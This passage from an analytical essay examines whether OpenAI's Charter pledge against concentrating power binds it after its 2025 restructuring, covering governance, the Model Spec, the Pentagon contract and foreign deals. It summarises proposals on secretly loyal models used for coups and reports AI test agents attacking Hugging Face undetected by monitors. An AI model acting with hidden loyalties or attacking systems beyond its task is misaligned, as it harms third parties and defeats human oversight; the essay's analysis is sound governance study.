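California's memorandum is between the attorney general and the nonprofit. If the PBC ignored the Charter, California would probably sue the nonprofit for failing to make its subsidiary keep the promise. The Superior Court in San Francisco would hear the case. The memorandum sets no penalty, so a judge would have to decide on a remedy. The agreement ends only if both sides agree in writing, so Bonta's successors could enforce it or agree to give it up.

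Some of the protections depend on the nonprofit's choices. It controls the PBC through special Class N shares, which its board may give up. California would have 21 days' notice of a change of control and could hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review it, but it has no veto and would have to sue to stop the change.

Whether an attorney general would sue is partly a political matter. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, published on the day of the announcement, stressed that both officials are elected and that OpenAI was now one of the world's most powerful organizations. Executives had told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California if it did not get its way, though Altman wrote that he had assured Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued. The state seems to have cared a good deal about this, because the memorandum opens with several paragraphs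 on OpenAI's jobs and taxes, and its first numbered commitment is to keep the headquarters in California. A state that benefits so much from a company has some reason to avoid a fight with it. But both offices had just spent months extracting concessions, and Jennings told the Financial Times that they were "not shy to go into the courtroom".

Not for Private Gain said that public oversight had become narrower but perhaps more active. The attorneys general supervise charities, and the charity now controlled less of the business. But they had specific terms to enforce, and OpenAI had agreed to regular meetings, quarterly for senior PBC staff and twice a year for members of the nonprofit's board. Todor Markov, who had called the Charter a smoke screen that April, told Obsolete that the outcome was better than he expected. He thought the nonprofit directors' duty to the mission gave the attorneys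 general a continuing way to enforce it.

Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff objected, saying "The AGs cannot sanitize OpenAI’s unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). He was correct on the narrow legal point, because California's memorandum states that it does not determine anyone's rights in other litigation.

### Whether concentrated power is a "safety and security" issue

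On most matters, the PBC's directors balance the three interests that OpenAI's lawyers listed in May. On safety and security issues, the PBC's certificate requires them to consider only the mission, and they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Not for Private Gain considered this among the most important concessions, but regretted that it did not clearly extend to other decisions where profit and mission might conflict. Its example was lobbying, one of the main ways a company can turn money into political power.

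The published agreements do not define "safety and security", but they apply the rule to everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role. This is partly circular, because the committee is itself authorized to act on safety and security. The nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority in a written consent of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not released. A separate contract between the nonprofit and the PBC was to give the committee its right of approval. California is entitled to a copy of the contract, but by September 2026 OpenAI had not published it or explained how it interprets "safety and security".

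The Charter is evidence that the rule does not cover concentrated power. In 2018 OpenAI put the power clause under "Broadly distributed benefits" and safety under a separate heading, so it treated the two as different subjects. The memorandum quotes part of the committee's authority, over "model development and deployment", a phrase that fits tests and safeguards better than the choice of customers.

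The attorneys general also seem to have had more immediate dangers in mind. WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* reported that in September 2025 they warned OpenAI about ChatGPT's effects on children and teenagers. Obsolete quotes their letter, in which they called recent deaths "unacceptable" and said that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely. The memorandum has a paragraph on risks to teenagers, but none on governments or companies that might use AI to dominate others.

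There are reasons to read the rule more broadly. It applies to issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", which is a wider category than issues related to models. The committee may also halt a release that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds, so it is not limited to the dangers OpenAI has chosen to measure. And some concentrations of power are security problems in the ordinary sense, such as a faction using a model to break into a rival's computers or a hostile state stealing a model.

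Directors could also consider concentrated power indirectly. When they deal with a safety issue, they may consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. If they were reviewing a model because it could carry out cyberattacks, they could properly ask who would gain power over whom from its release. The narrow reading seems more likely for share ownership, lobbying and routine contracts, and the broad one is plausible where power would come from a dangerous capability.

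Changes to OpenAI's tax filings do not affect the rule. Fortune (2026) reported that the nonprofit had removed the last references to safety from the mission statement in its annual tax form. But California's memorandum ties the mission to the nonprofit's certificate, and Delaware says the mission includes the technology's "safe development and distribution".

### A hypothetical sale to one security service

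Suppose OpenAI trained a model well ahead of any competitor's, and one country's security service offered a very large sum to be the model's only user for five years. The power clause would apply even on its narrow reading, because the service would be a customer. Few commercial contracts could concentrate power more directly, although the service might reply that an elected government's power is not undue.

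The PBC's executives would negotiate the contract, and its board would presumably vote on it because of its size. The nonprofit would have to approve it in writing only if it amounted to a sale of "material assets" or of the company. A contract that handed over the model permanently might well qualify. A five-year exclusive license is harder to classify, and the memorandum leaves the details to other documents. Most of what follows depends on whether OpenAI treated the deal as a safety and security issue.

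| | Treated as a safety and security issue | Treated as an ordinary business decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The PBC's board, with the approval of the Safety and Security Committee | The PBC's board |
| Interests that count | The mission only | The mission, people materially affected, and shareholders |
| Shareholders' gain from the price | Directors must ignore it | Directors may weigh it |
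| Who inside OpenAI could stop it | The committee | The nonprofit's board, by replacing PBC directors |

The price could matter even in the middle column. Directors may not consider what shareholders would earn from the sale, but the rule lets them consider whether the money would advance the mission. OpenAI has argued for years that it needs enormous sums to pursue the mission, and a director could sincerely conclude that the service's money would pay for research that benefits everyone.

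Even if the deal were treated as ordinary business, the directors could refuse it because it conflicted with the public benefit or because of its effect on the people the service might watch. The law would allow but not require them to apply the power clause, and a director who voted for the sale could say that the competing interests, on balance, favored it.

The nonprofit's board would be the obvious body to object, but at the time of the agreements, all its members except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, also sat on the PBC's board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says these directors "largely defer to Altman". Kolter is allowed to attend PBC board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get, so he would probably hear of a sale that reached the board. He could then ask his committee to treat it as a security matter, and whether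 the power clause has any effect in practice might depend on his doing so.

Directors who refused the sale could also lose their seats. Delaware's announcement gives the nonprofit "sole power" to appoint PBC directors, but not sole power to remove them. Not for Private Gain found in the certificate that shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. With 26% of the shares, the nonprofit could not block such a vote alone. The holders of the other 74% would need about nine-tenths of their own shares to vote together, which would be difficult but not impossible for a few large investors to arrange. The nonprofit would still choose the replacements. Altman called a stock market listing "the most likely path" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), and a listing would change who those investors were.

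A shareholder could in theory sue the PBC's directors for neglecting the public benefit, but only with a significant stake. According to Not for Private Gain, there was no known reported case in which a shareholder had enforced a Delaware PBC's mission. Most of OpenAI's investors would profit from the sale. The nonprofit has a large enough stake to sue, but nearly all of its directors also sit on the board they would be suing.

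That leaves the attorneys general, who might not know about the sale in time. It would require 21 days' notice only if it changed control of the company. Otherwise, they might learn of it at a quarterly meeting or from the press. They could then argue that the nonprofit's directors had breached their duty to the mission, or that OpenAI had broken its promise about the Charter's principles. For the Charter argument, they would have to persuade a judge that the sale concentrated power "unduly". If the buyer were an American agency, a state official would also be asking a court to interfere with the federal government's security work.

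If the attorneys general did nothing, the public would have few other ways to challenge the sale. Before the agreements, the nonprofit-law scholar Rose Chan Loui suggested in the podcast *Judge plants a legal time bomb under OpenAI* that a judge who thought an attorney general was holding back for political reasons could appoint a "special interest party" to represent the public. She was discussing Musk's case, and it is unclear whether a court would do this for a single contract. Ordinary citizens also lack the connection to the charity that Musk had as a donor. People the service spied on or countries it threatened would have no obvious claim under the agreements.

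Some scholars doubt that the nonprofit's directors should have more power. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) criticize OpenAI and Anthropic for letting "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit investors must give up. They found only one earlier example, at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's when Unilever owned it. In their view, the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. The comparison is limited, because investors' losses might be a small part of what is at stake in the sale of a frontier model. But their objection also applies to the power clause, because a few directors whom nobody outside OpenAI elected would decide which government's power was undue.

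### The 26% stake and the end of the profit caps

The attorneys general did not require OpenAI to keep the profit caps. When the recapitalization closed, the nonprofit held 26% of the PBC, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. These figures are shares of the company's value. Control comes separately from the Class N shares, although Fortune wrote that the nonprofit had "ceded 74% control".

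Whether the nonprofit gained or lost financially depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Let *V* be the company's total value and *C* the most that all the other holders could have received under the caps. Once every cap had been reached, the nonprofit's stake would have been worth *V* − *C*. Its stake is now worth 0.26*V*, leaving aside a warrant that could bring it more shares. The old arrangement is better for the nonprofit when *V* − *C* > 0.26*V*, or *V* > *C*/0.74.

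OpenAI has not disclosed the real caps, so any value for *C* is an assumption. If *C* were $1 trillion, the two arrangements would be equal at about $1.35 trillion.

| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share under the caps, if *C* is $1 trillion | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
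| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $30.9 trillion | $29.9 trillion | $8.0 trillion |

The last row uses a value for OpenAI that Obsolete derived from the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth. The crossover depends heavily on the assumption about the caps, and would come at about $680 billion with *C* at $500 billion and about $2.7 trillion with *C* at $2 trillion. The table leaves out a small stake the nonprofit held under the old structure, about 2% according to press reports in 2023.

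The nonprofit therefore gave up most of what it would have received if OpenAI were extremely successful, in return for much more if its success were ordinary. In a March 2026 funding round, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. On the $1 trillion assumption, that is below the crossover, so the nonprofit was richer than it would have been under the caps. However, its 26% stake can shrink when OpenAI issues new shares. Not for Private Gain calculated that if all the $122 billion raised in that round went into new shares, the stake would have fallen to 22.3%, or about $190 billion.

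The warrant would make up for some of the loss by giving the nonprofit additional shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion at closing, so a tenfold increase would value it at roughly $5 trillion if it issues no new shares. Obsolete cited a report in The Information that the extra shares could then be worth "hundreds of billions of dollars". In the table, the nonprofit is $2.7 trillion worse off at that value.

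Altman argued that the caps, a safeguard against dominance by one company, were no longer needed. He wrote in May 2025 that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". Obsolete concluded that investors now saw a real chance of reaching the caps, since they would otherwise have no reason to fight to remove them. OpenAI had given Bonta a different reason, that investors and employees wanted shares they could easily understand. Both motives may have been present, since an unfamiliar limit can put off a buyer who does not expect to reach it.

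Jennings had Moelis analyze the deal, and Bonta's decision not to object relied on a representation that it was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it the greatest theft in human history. He estimated that control alone should have been worth 20 to 40 percent of the company, before counting the profits above the caps. His figure would be fair only if the nonprofit had sold its control, and OpenAI insisted that it had not. Not for Private Gain took a middle position, calling the nonprofit's new powers "a significant downgrade" from its earlier control of management and saying it could not fully assess the stake without the terms of the warrant and the old caps.

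Removing the caps changes who would be rich if OpenAI succeeded on the scale its founders imagined, though it does not in itself breach the power clause, which covers only uses of AI. If OpenAI were worth $5 trillion, shareholders other than the charity would have $3.7 trillion, compared with $1 trillion under the assumed caps. That wealth would be spread among Microsoft, funds and employees, who have no duty to spend it for humanity's benefit. The caps would have left $4 trillion with one charity, which has that duty but is run by a handful of directors.

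The new stake also affects how the nonprofit might see a deal like the one with the security service, because the nonprofit now shares in every gain from the start instead of mainly in profits above the caps. If the contract added $100 billion to OpenAI's value, the nonprofit's stake would rise by $26 billion. The PBC's directors would have to ignore that gain, like any other stockholder's, if they treated the sale as a safety and security issue, but they could count it in the sale's favor if they treated the sale as ordinary business.

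## Whether the pledge reaches OpenAI's customers, model rules and risk assessments

Few sales of OpenAI's technology are large enough to go before its directors. For the rest, the company relies on written rules about what customers may do, how its models should respond, and which dangers it must assess before a release. The power clause concerns "uses" of AI, so even if it is read narrowly, as a limit on customers alone, OpenAI would have to apply it through these rules.

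### What customers may do

Every customer has to accept OpenAI's usage policies. Until January 2024 these banned activities with a high risk of physical harm, such as "military and warfare". On 10 January OpenAI replaced the list with a shorter one, which still barred customers from using its services to hurt people or develop weapons but dropped the general ban on military use. Sam Biddle reported the change in The Intercept two days later. OpenAI said it had wanted broad principles that were easy to remember, and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to secure widely used software.

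The old ban did not mention concentrated power, but because it ruled out armies as customers, OpenAI never had to decide whether its models gave an army too much power. Now it has to judge each case. Under its October 2025 policies, customers need OpenAI's approval to use its services for national security or intelligence, but the company does not explain in them what would lead it to refuse.

The policies also forbid political campaigning and lobbying, which includes producing political messages at scale, according to the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025). This limits one way of using AI to gain power, for governments and their opponents alike. But the ban would not cover a president who asked ChatGPT for a plan to replace independent judges with loyal ones, because that is neither campaigning nor lobbying.

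### How the models should behave

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should respond. Each rule has a level of authority. Developers and users can change many of the defaults, but nobody can override a "root" rule in a conversation, not even OpenAI through its hidden instructions to the model.

The October 2025 version begins with red lines for "all deployments of our models", which rule out using the models for "persecution or mass surveillance" and for "eroding participation in civic processes". Mass surveillance and keeping people out of politics are both old ways of holding on to power, so these red lines come closer to the power clause than anything in the usage policies. But none of them mentions concentrated power or the illegitimate seizure of it. A model should still refuse to help plan a military coup, because a root rule forbids helping with illicit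 behavior. That rule is less useful against a leader who takes control through a series of lawful steps, or who appoints the people who decide what is lawful.

The root rule on politics is narrower. A model may write a candidate a persuasive speech for a general audience, but it may not write posts that play on young Britons' economic worries to turn them against their government, or exploit a neighbor's insecurities to change his vote.

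OpenAI's wording came closer to the clause in March 2026, when *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) opened with a preference for widely available AI over AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few". This is an aim for the company rather than an instruction to its models. OpenAI said it does not want models to pursue humanity's benefit on their own initiative. It said that training them to obey or refuse according to its own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

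That is a serious argument against copying the power clause into the Model Spec. If models turned customers away for having too much power, the company that trained them would gain a great deal of power itself. The argument is weaker against a specific rule, such as one that bars models from helping anyone cancel an election. Such a rule would resemble the firm limits OpenAI already sets on weapons.

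Anthropic has written such a rule into the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. The rule forbids Claude to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity in *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, welcomed this attention to takeovers by humans, but thought that preventing them would depend more on human decisions than on how models behave. A commenter asked what an OpenAI model was supposed to do in such a situation, and what harm it would do to add a commitment against concentrated power, including OpenAI's own, to the Model Spec.

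OpenAI updated the Model Spec again on 18 August 2026. The changes it listed in its *Model Release Notes* concern teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own limits, and do not mention power.

The researcher's doubt about relying on models has a practical basis. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) points out that a model ordered to audit someone may have no way of knowing that officials chose the person for political reasons. A human auditor might learn this from the news, but a model may see only its own task. A government could therefore carry out a purge by giving thousands of models ordinary-looking audits, without any model breaking its rules. OpenAI also tells its models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. These instructions make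 sense for the great majority of users, but they make a political purge harder to notice.

### Which dangers OpenAI assesses

OpenAI has two documents for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks three capabilities that could cause severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Not for Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not revised the framework since April 2025, although it had promised an update that August.

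OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. One of its four risk categories is "harmful manipulation".

| Danger | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Listed, with three risk tiers |
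| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Listed, with three risk tiers |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Part of "loss of control" |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research | Listed with biological and chemical weapons |
| Models that escape human control | Partly covered by research | Listed, with three mostly exploratory tiers |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Removed | Listed, without tiers |
| Concentrated power | Not listed | Not listed |

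Persuasion is the closest of these to concentrated power. OpenAI tracked it in the first version of the Preparedness Framework, where the highest level was a model able to "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interests. A politician with sole use of such a model might win every election without breaking a law. When OpenAI dropped the category, it said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, its limits on campaigning and its investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi accepted that society has to respond to many kinds of persuasion, but thought OpenAI should still track the danger. Fortune (2025) reported similar complaints from others.

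In the newer framework, manipulation includes election interference and campaigns to "undermine democratic processes". According to Not for Private Gain, OpenAI risks penalties under California law if it does not follow this framework, so its commitments there have more legal force than those in the Preparedness Framework. But the part on manipulation does not yet contain much that OpenAI could break. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", has set no level at which a model would be too persuasive to release, and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

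OpenAI has a reasonable explanation for leaving out concentrated power. Both frameworks mostly cover what a model can do, which testers can measure before anyone uses it. Whether a model concentrates power depends on who has it and who does not. The same model might strengthen a democracy if every party, court and newspaper could use it, but threaten that democracy if only the president could. Testers could not distinguish these cases by testing the model alone. OpenAI could instead assess its plan for distributing a model by asking who would have access, for how long, and whether their rivals would have anything comparable, but neither framework requires this.

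### The Pentagon contract

OpenAI announced on 28 February 2026 that it would supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems. A day earlier, President Trump had ordered the government to stop working with Anthropic and label it a supply-chain risk, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. Anthropic had refused to change its existing contract to permit "all lawful use", a demand thezvi called "highly unusual language" in *A Tale of Three Contracts*.

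OpenAI accepted similar wording, "all lawful purposes", but said it had three red lines of its own. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes some of the contract's text, which is more qualified than the red lines.

| OpenAI's red line | Wording in the contract | What it seems to leave open |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and, since 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance of them | Surveillance of foreigners abroad |
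| No directing autonomous weapons | No independent direction of weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control" | Cases where those rules do not require it |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | None that need a human's approval "under the same authorities" | Decisions that those rules let a machine make |

The contract's limits on weapons and automated decisions depend on the government's own rules, and the Pentagon can rewrite its policies. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. The published text gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which supports OpenAI's answer. But the general phrase about law, regulation and policy has no date, so a government lawyer could argue that it means whatever rules are in force at the time.

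OpenAI relied more on its technical controls. It would run the models in the cloud rather than on military devices, keep "full discretion" over its safety systems, and involve staff with security clearances. These controls protect well against autonomous weapons, since a drone that loses its connection would also lose the model. They protect less well against surveillance, because analysts can sift through personal data in the cloud as easily as anywhere else. OpenAI could use automated classifiers to look for forbidden requests, but a request might not reveal its purpose, just as a model asked to do one audit might not be told the political reason for it.

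Surveillance drew some of the strongest objections. Windows on Theory argued that authoritarian governments had always depended on watching their own citizens, and that AI could now identify people from supposedly anonymous data on a much larger scale. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned in early March. She thought surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorization deserved more deliberation than OpenAI gave them. Altman conceded that the company had rushed the announcement.

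OpenAI and the Pentagon added the wording about domestic surveillance on 2 March. It closes an important gap by covering personal data that the government buys from commercial brokers. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. For now, this excludes the agencies most likely to spy on foreigners in bulk. But the contract still protects only Americans, whereas in the Model Spec OpenAI ruled out mass surveillance of anyone, and in the Charter it said its primary duty was to humanity.

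The provision on police work has more to do with concentrated power than either side's public arguments suggested. The contract bars the military from using the system for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". That act, passed in 1878, generally stops the federal government from using the army as a police force. Its best-known exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets a president send troops into American cities. The contract therefore seems to allow domestic use when a president's power over citizens is greatest.

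Nobody in these exchanges appears to have cited the power clause. OpenAI did not mention the Charter when it defended the contract. Not for Private Gain discussed the Charter and the contract separately in its September 2026 report, and its question about the Charter was again about the stop-and-assist clause. The dispute was mostly about whether particular acts would be lawful and whether a human would approve them. The power clause would also have required OpenAI to consider whether the military, or the president who commands it, would gain too much power even if every act was lawful.

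The campaigners asked whether the Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the contract, and OpenAI had not answered publicly by September. The committee's authority covers deployment, which seems to include installing models on a classified network. If OpenAI did not consult the committee, it probably treated the contract as ordinary business, which would let its directors weigh shareholders' interests in the decision.

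OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Anthropic's experience suggests that doing so would harm the company. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. OpenAI's main safeguard is also its ability to influence its own models, so the government could make the same argument against OpenAI.

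### OpenAI's national security principles

OpenAI dealt with concentrated power much more directly on 8 July, when it published principles for work with military, intelligence and police agencies, separate from the general principles Altman had issued in April. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) confirmed that the new principles covered the existing Pentagon work. The company said it had consulted employees and brought in David Kris, a national security expert, but it did not mention the Safety and Security Committee.

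In the principles, OpenAI acknowledged that giving powerful AI to any government "risks concentrating power". It accepted an obligation to make sure that AI "strengthens democratic institutions and avoids concentration of power". This wording is very close to the Charter's power clause but omits "unduly", and OpenAI did not cite the Charter. The company also said it will not support the use of AI to punish people for exercising their rights, to fabricate evidence, or to get around "the elections, oversight and audit requirements" that keep officials accountable.

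These are the clearest limits OpenAI has published on how governments may use its models to gain power. They fill part of the gap in the Model Spec, since a government that used AI to cancel an election would plainly violate them. But they apply only to national security and law enforcement. OpenAI compares its decisions under them to "case law", in which each decision will guide later ones, but it promises only to share what it learns "with the company", not to publish it as courts do. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell whether OpenAI has ever refused a government.

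### Deals with foreign governments

In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a program to help governments build data centers and adopt its products. OpenAI presented the program as a way to spread "democratic AI", which it said included "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control" and would "discourage the concentration of power". Belshaw quotes the announcement in *Authoritarian versions of AI used to consolidate power*.

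The program's first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies whose citizens cannot vote their rulers out. OpenAI and several other companies agreed to build a very large data center in Abu Dhabi with G42, an Emirati company. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the partner's political, commercial and security power was already highly concentrated.

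The deal does not necessarily break the power clause, because people across the region could use the data center's computing power for ordinary purposes rather than surveillance. OpenAI would also have more control over the models if it ran them there itself than if the Emirates used another developer's. But OpenAI's own description of democratic AI is hard to apply to a state whose government is not under democratic control.

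OpenAI seems to have had such partners in mind when it wrote in its July principles that some important allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". For them, it would consider strategic alignment, but also human rights, oversight and each project's risks. The eight countries it named that month as partners in its cyber defense program, including Canada, Japan and Germany, all hold competitive elections. So OpenAI may already be more selective about sharing sensitive capabilities than about where it builds data centers.

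### What a testable rule would contain

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar proposed more precise rules in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organization Forethought. They note that anyone seizing a country has always needed many people to cooperate, and that soldiers and officials can refuse. AI could remove this check by doing their work. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obeyed only him. Someone at an AI company could train models that appeared to serve their users but were secretly loyal to him and would side with him in a crisis. A few insiders could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, hack and persuade better than anyone who might resist.

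To counter these dangers, they want developers and governments to agree on rules that forbid AI from helping with a coup, whoever gives the order. They recommend audits for secret loyalties, strong security against tampering, and more public information about what models can do and how companies use their computing power. They also want several independent institutions to have access to advanced capabilities, so that no single group has a decisive advantage.

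An outsider could check many of these measures. A tester could ask a model for a plan to arrest the opposition, first on behalf of the president and then as if the request came from OpenAI. Auditors could examine training data and records of who changed a model. A company could require two people to approve any large internal use of its strongest system and let an outside body inspect the logs. These checks would show whether OpenAI had guarded against some of the worst cases, though they would not define "unduly" in general.

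OpenAI already has some of these protections. A secret loyalty would violate a root rule in the Model Spec, which allows a model to pursue only goals that follow from the published rules and its legitimate instructions. But a published rule would not deter someone who trained a model to betray its users, and that person would hide the loyalty from ordinary tests. OpenAI's March 2026 evaluation suite tests each part of the Model Spec with a few representative examples, so it would probably miss a loyalty that appeared only in rare circumstances.

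OpenAI lists multi-party approval and detailed logging among its protections for model weights. These make it harder to steal a model, but they do not limit what an executive may do with models the company is already running. OpenAI has also described "rail free" models, which lack the usual restrictions, as very useful for safety testing. They are, but they would also be useful to an insider who wanted help that the public versions refuse.

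An incident in July 2026 suggests that OpenAI's internal monitoring was not good enough to catch a careful insider. About 700 AI agents OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own agents were responsible, according to Not for Private Gain, and the monitors that read models' reasoning had not been running on those tests. No human had ordered the attack, but if OpenAI missed hundreds of its own agents breaking into another company, it would have struggled to notice an executive quietly using a few of them.

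The proposals also have drawbacks and limits. Broad access protects against a monopoly on dangerous capabilities but gives more people the chance to misuse them. OpenAI deliberately concentrates access to some of its cyber and biology tools for this reason, restricting them to trusted partners. A rule against coups would require someone to decide which side is the legitimate government when both claim to be. The report is about the seizure of states, so its proposals would do little about a company that used AI to dominate an industry.

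### Whether elected governments should decide instead

OpenAI has responded to demands that it police governments by saying it has no right to. In its July principles, it said that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, not "a small group of private actors". If OpenAI's managers could veto a defense policy because they thought it gave the state too much power, they would hold considerable power themselves, and voters could not remove them. Fried and Reiter made much the same objection to the nonprofit's directors. OpenAI adds that if democracies go without advanced AI while authoritarian states acquire it, power will shift toward unaccountable governments.

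This argument is persuasive for most decisions. A software supplier has no special expertise in how many people should guard a border or when an army should use force, and legislators and courts at least have a recognized claim to decide. The argument is much weaker when a government uses AI to escape the control of legislators, courts and voters, which is when a pledge about concentrated power would matter most. OpenAI partly accepts this, since it leaves such decisions to governments only "as long as governments are accountable to their publics". Under its own principles, OpenAI has to judge whether a government still meets that condition, though it can narrow that role.

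OpenAI has also tried to strengthen the official overseers. Its *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), published that August, promised $5 million in training, technical support and product credits. The company also plans to test tools that would let authorized reviewers trace how AI contributed to a government decision, and the findings would stay with the reviewers. This is a sensible way to help, because an inspector with the right clearance can see things that a supplier cannot. But $5 million is very little for a company of OpenAI's size, and overseers who depend on its credits may be less willing to criticize its products. Overseers can also lose their jobs. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within.

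The case for deferring to governments does not apply to OpenAI's other customers. A corporation that used OpenAI's models to crush competitors or capture a regulator would not answer to voters. The July principles would not apply to that corporation or to OpenAI's own use of its models.

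## OpenAI's new principles of 2026 and the old Charter

The July rules for government work were a narrower version of a promise OpenAI had made to everyone three months earlier. On 26 April 2026, Altman published five principles for the whole company: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Under democratization, he wrote that OpenAI would "resist the potential of this technology to consolidate power" among "the few".

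This is the closest OpenAI has come to rewriting the power clause. The phrase "the few" was already in Altman's draft announcement of December 2015, and by using it again he returned to the founders' original worry about who controls AI.

### Two lists of principles

The 2026 principles did not replace the Charter. Altman did not mention the Charter in his post. It was still on OpenAI's website in late June, and the campaigners at Not for Private Gain found it there in September. Taking it down would break a promise that OpenAI made to California and Delaware before the recapitalization.

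OpenAI now has two lists of principles to guide its work. It introduces the Charter as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission", and Altman introduced his five as "the principles that guide our work". He did not explain which list prevails if they conflict. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) named the five principles as its guide and left out the Charter.

The two lists would usually lead to the same decision, so OpenAI can reasonably keep both. But according to Delaware's announcement, the PBC is to use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. If managers consult the newer list, an attorney general could ask what role the older one still has. Under the principle of adaptability, Altman promised that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", and his post would have been the natural place to start explaining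 the change.

### The power clause and the first principle compared

| Element | Power clause, 2018 | First principle, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promise | OpenAI, then a nonprofit | OpenAI, in a post by its chief executive |
| What OpenAI will do | "Avoid enabling" | "Resist" |
| What the promise is about | "Uses of AI or AGI" | "The potential of this technology" |
| How much concentration is too much | Power concentrated "unduly" | Power "in the hands of the few" |
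| Who should make decisions about AI | Not mentioned | Democratic processes, "not just" AI labs |
| Place in the 2025 agreements | Part of the Charter, which the PBC must publish | None |

The new phrase, "the potential of this technology", is much broader than the Charter's "uses". It can cover share ownership, lobbying, or a laboratory that keeps its best model for its own staff. The Charter's power clause gave critics no basis for objecting to the end of the profit caps, but under the new wording they could fairly ask how removing the caps resisted the consolidation of power.

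The first principle also applies more clearly to OpenAI itself than the Charter's power clause does. Altman began his post by contrasting a future in which power is decentralized among people with one in which "a small handful of companies" use and control superintelligence. OpenAI is an obvious candidate to be one of those companies. The Charter has no comparable passage, so its power clause can be read as a rule for customers alone.

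However, the first principle's verb, "resist", is weaker than the Charter's "avoid enabling". The Charter's wording restrains OpenAI's own conduct, so a single sale could break the pledge. Resisting means working against a tendency in the technology, which OpenAI could do and still fail. If OpenAI sold one security service exclusive use of its best model, the Charter's power clause would require it to ask whether that sale unduly concentrated power. Under the first principle, it could answer that it resists concentration in general by offering ChatGPT free to everyone, and that one contract does not change the overall effect.

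Dropping "unduly" makes the standard stricter on paper. OpenAI can no longer say that a concentration of power is acceptable because the holder earned it or has a legal right to it. But "the few" is just as vague. It might mean a dozen companies or one government, and even an elected government is a small group acting for a large one. The Charter's "unduly" at least left room to ask whether such a group was legitimate.

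The second principle now covers the other half of the old clause, about uses that "harm humanity". In it, Altman accepts a responsibility to build and deploy AI in a way that "minimizes harm", and says this will mean caution at first and fewer restrictions as evidence accumulates. He also gives users "very broad latitude". Weighing harm against latitude is more realistic than the Charter's flat promise to avoid harmful uses, but it leaves OpenAI more room to decide that a risky use is worthwhile.

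### What the 2026 principles leave out

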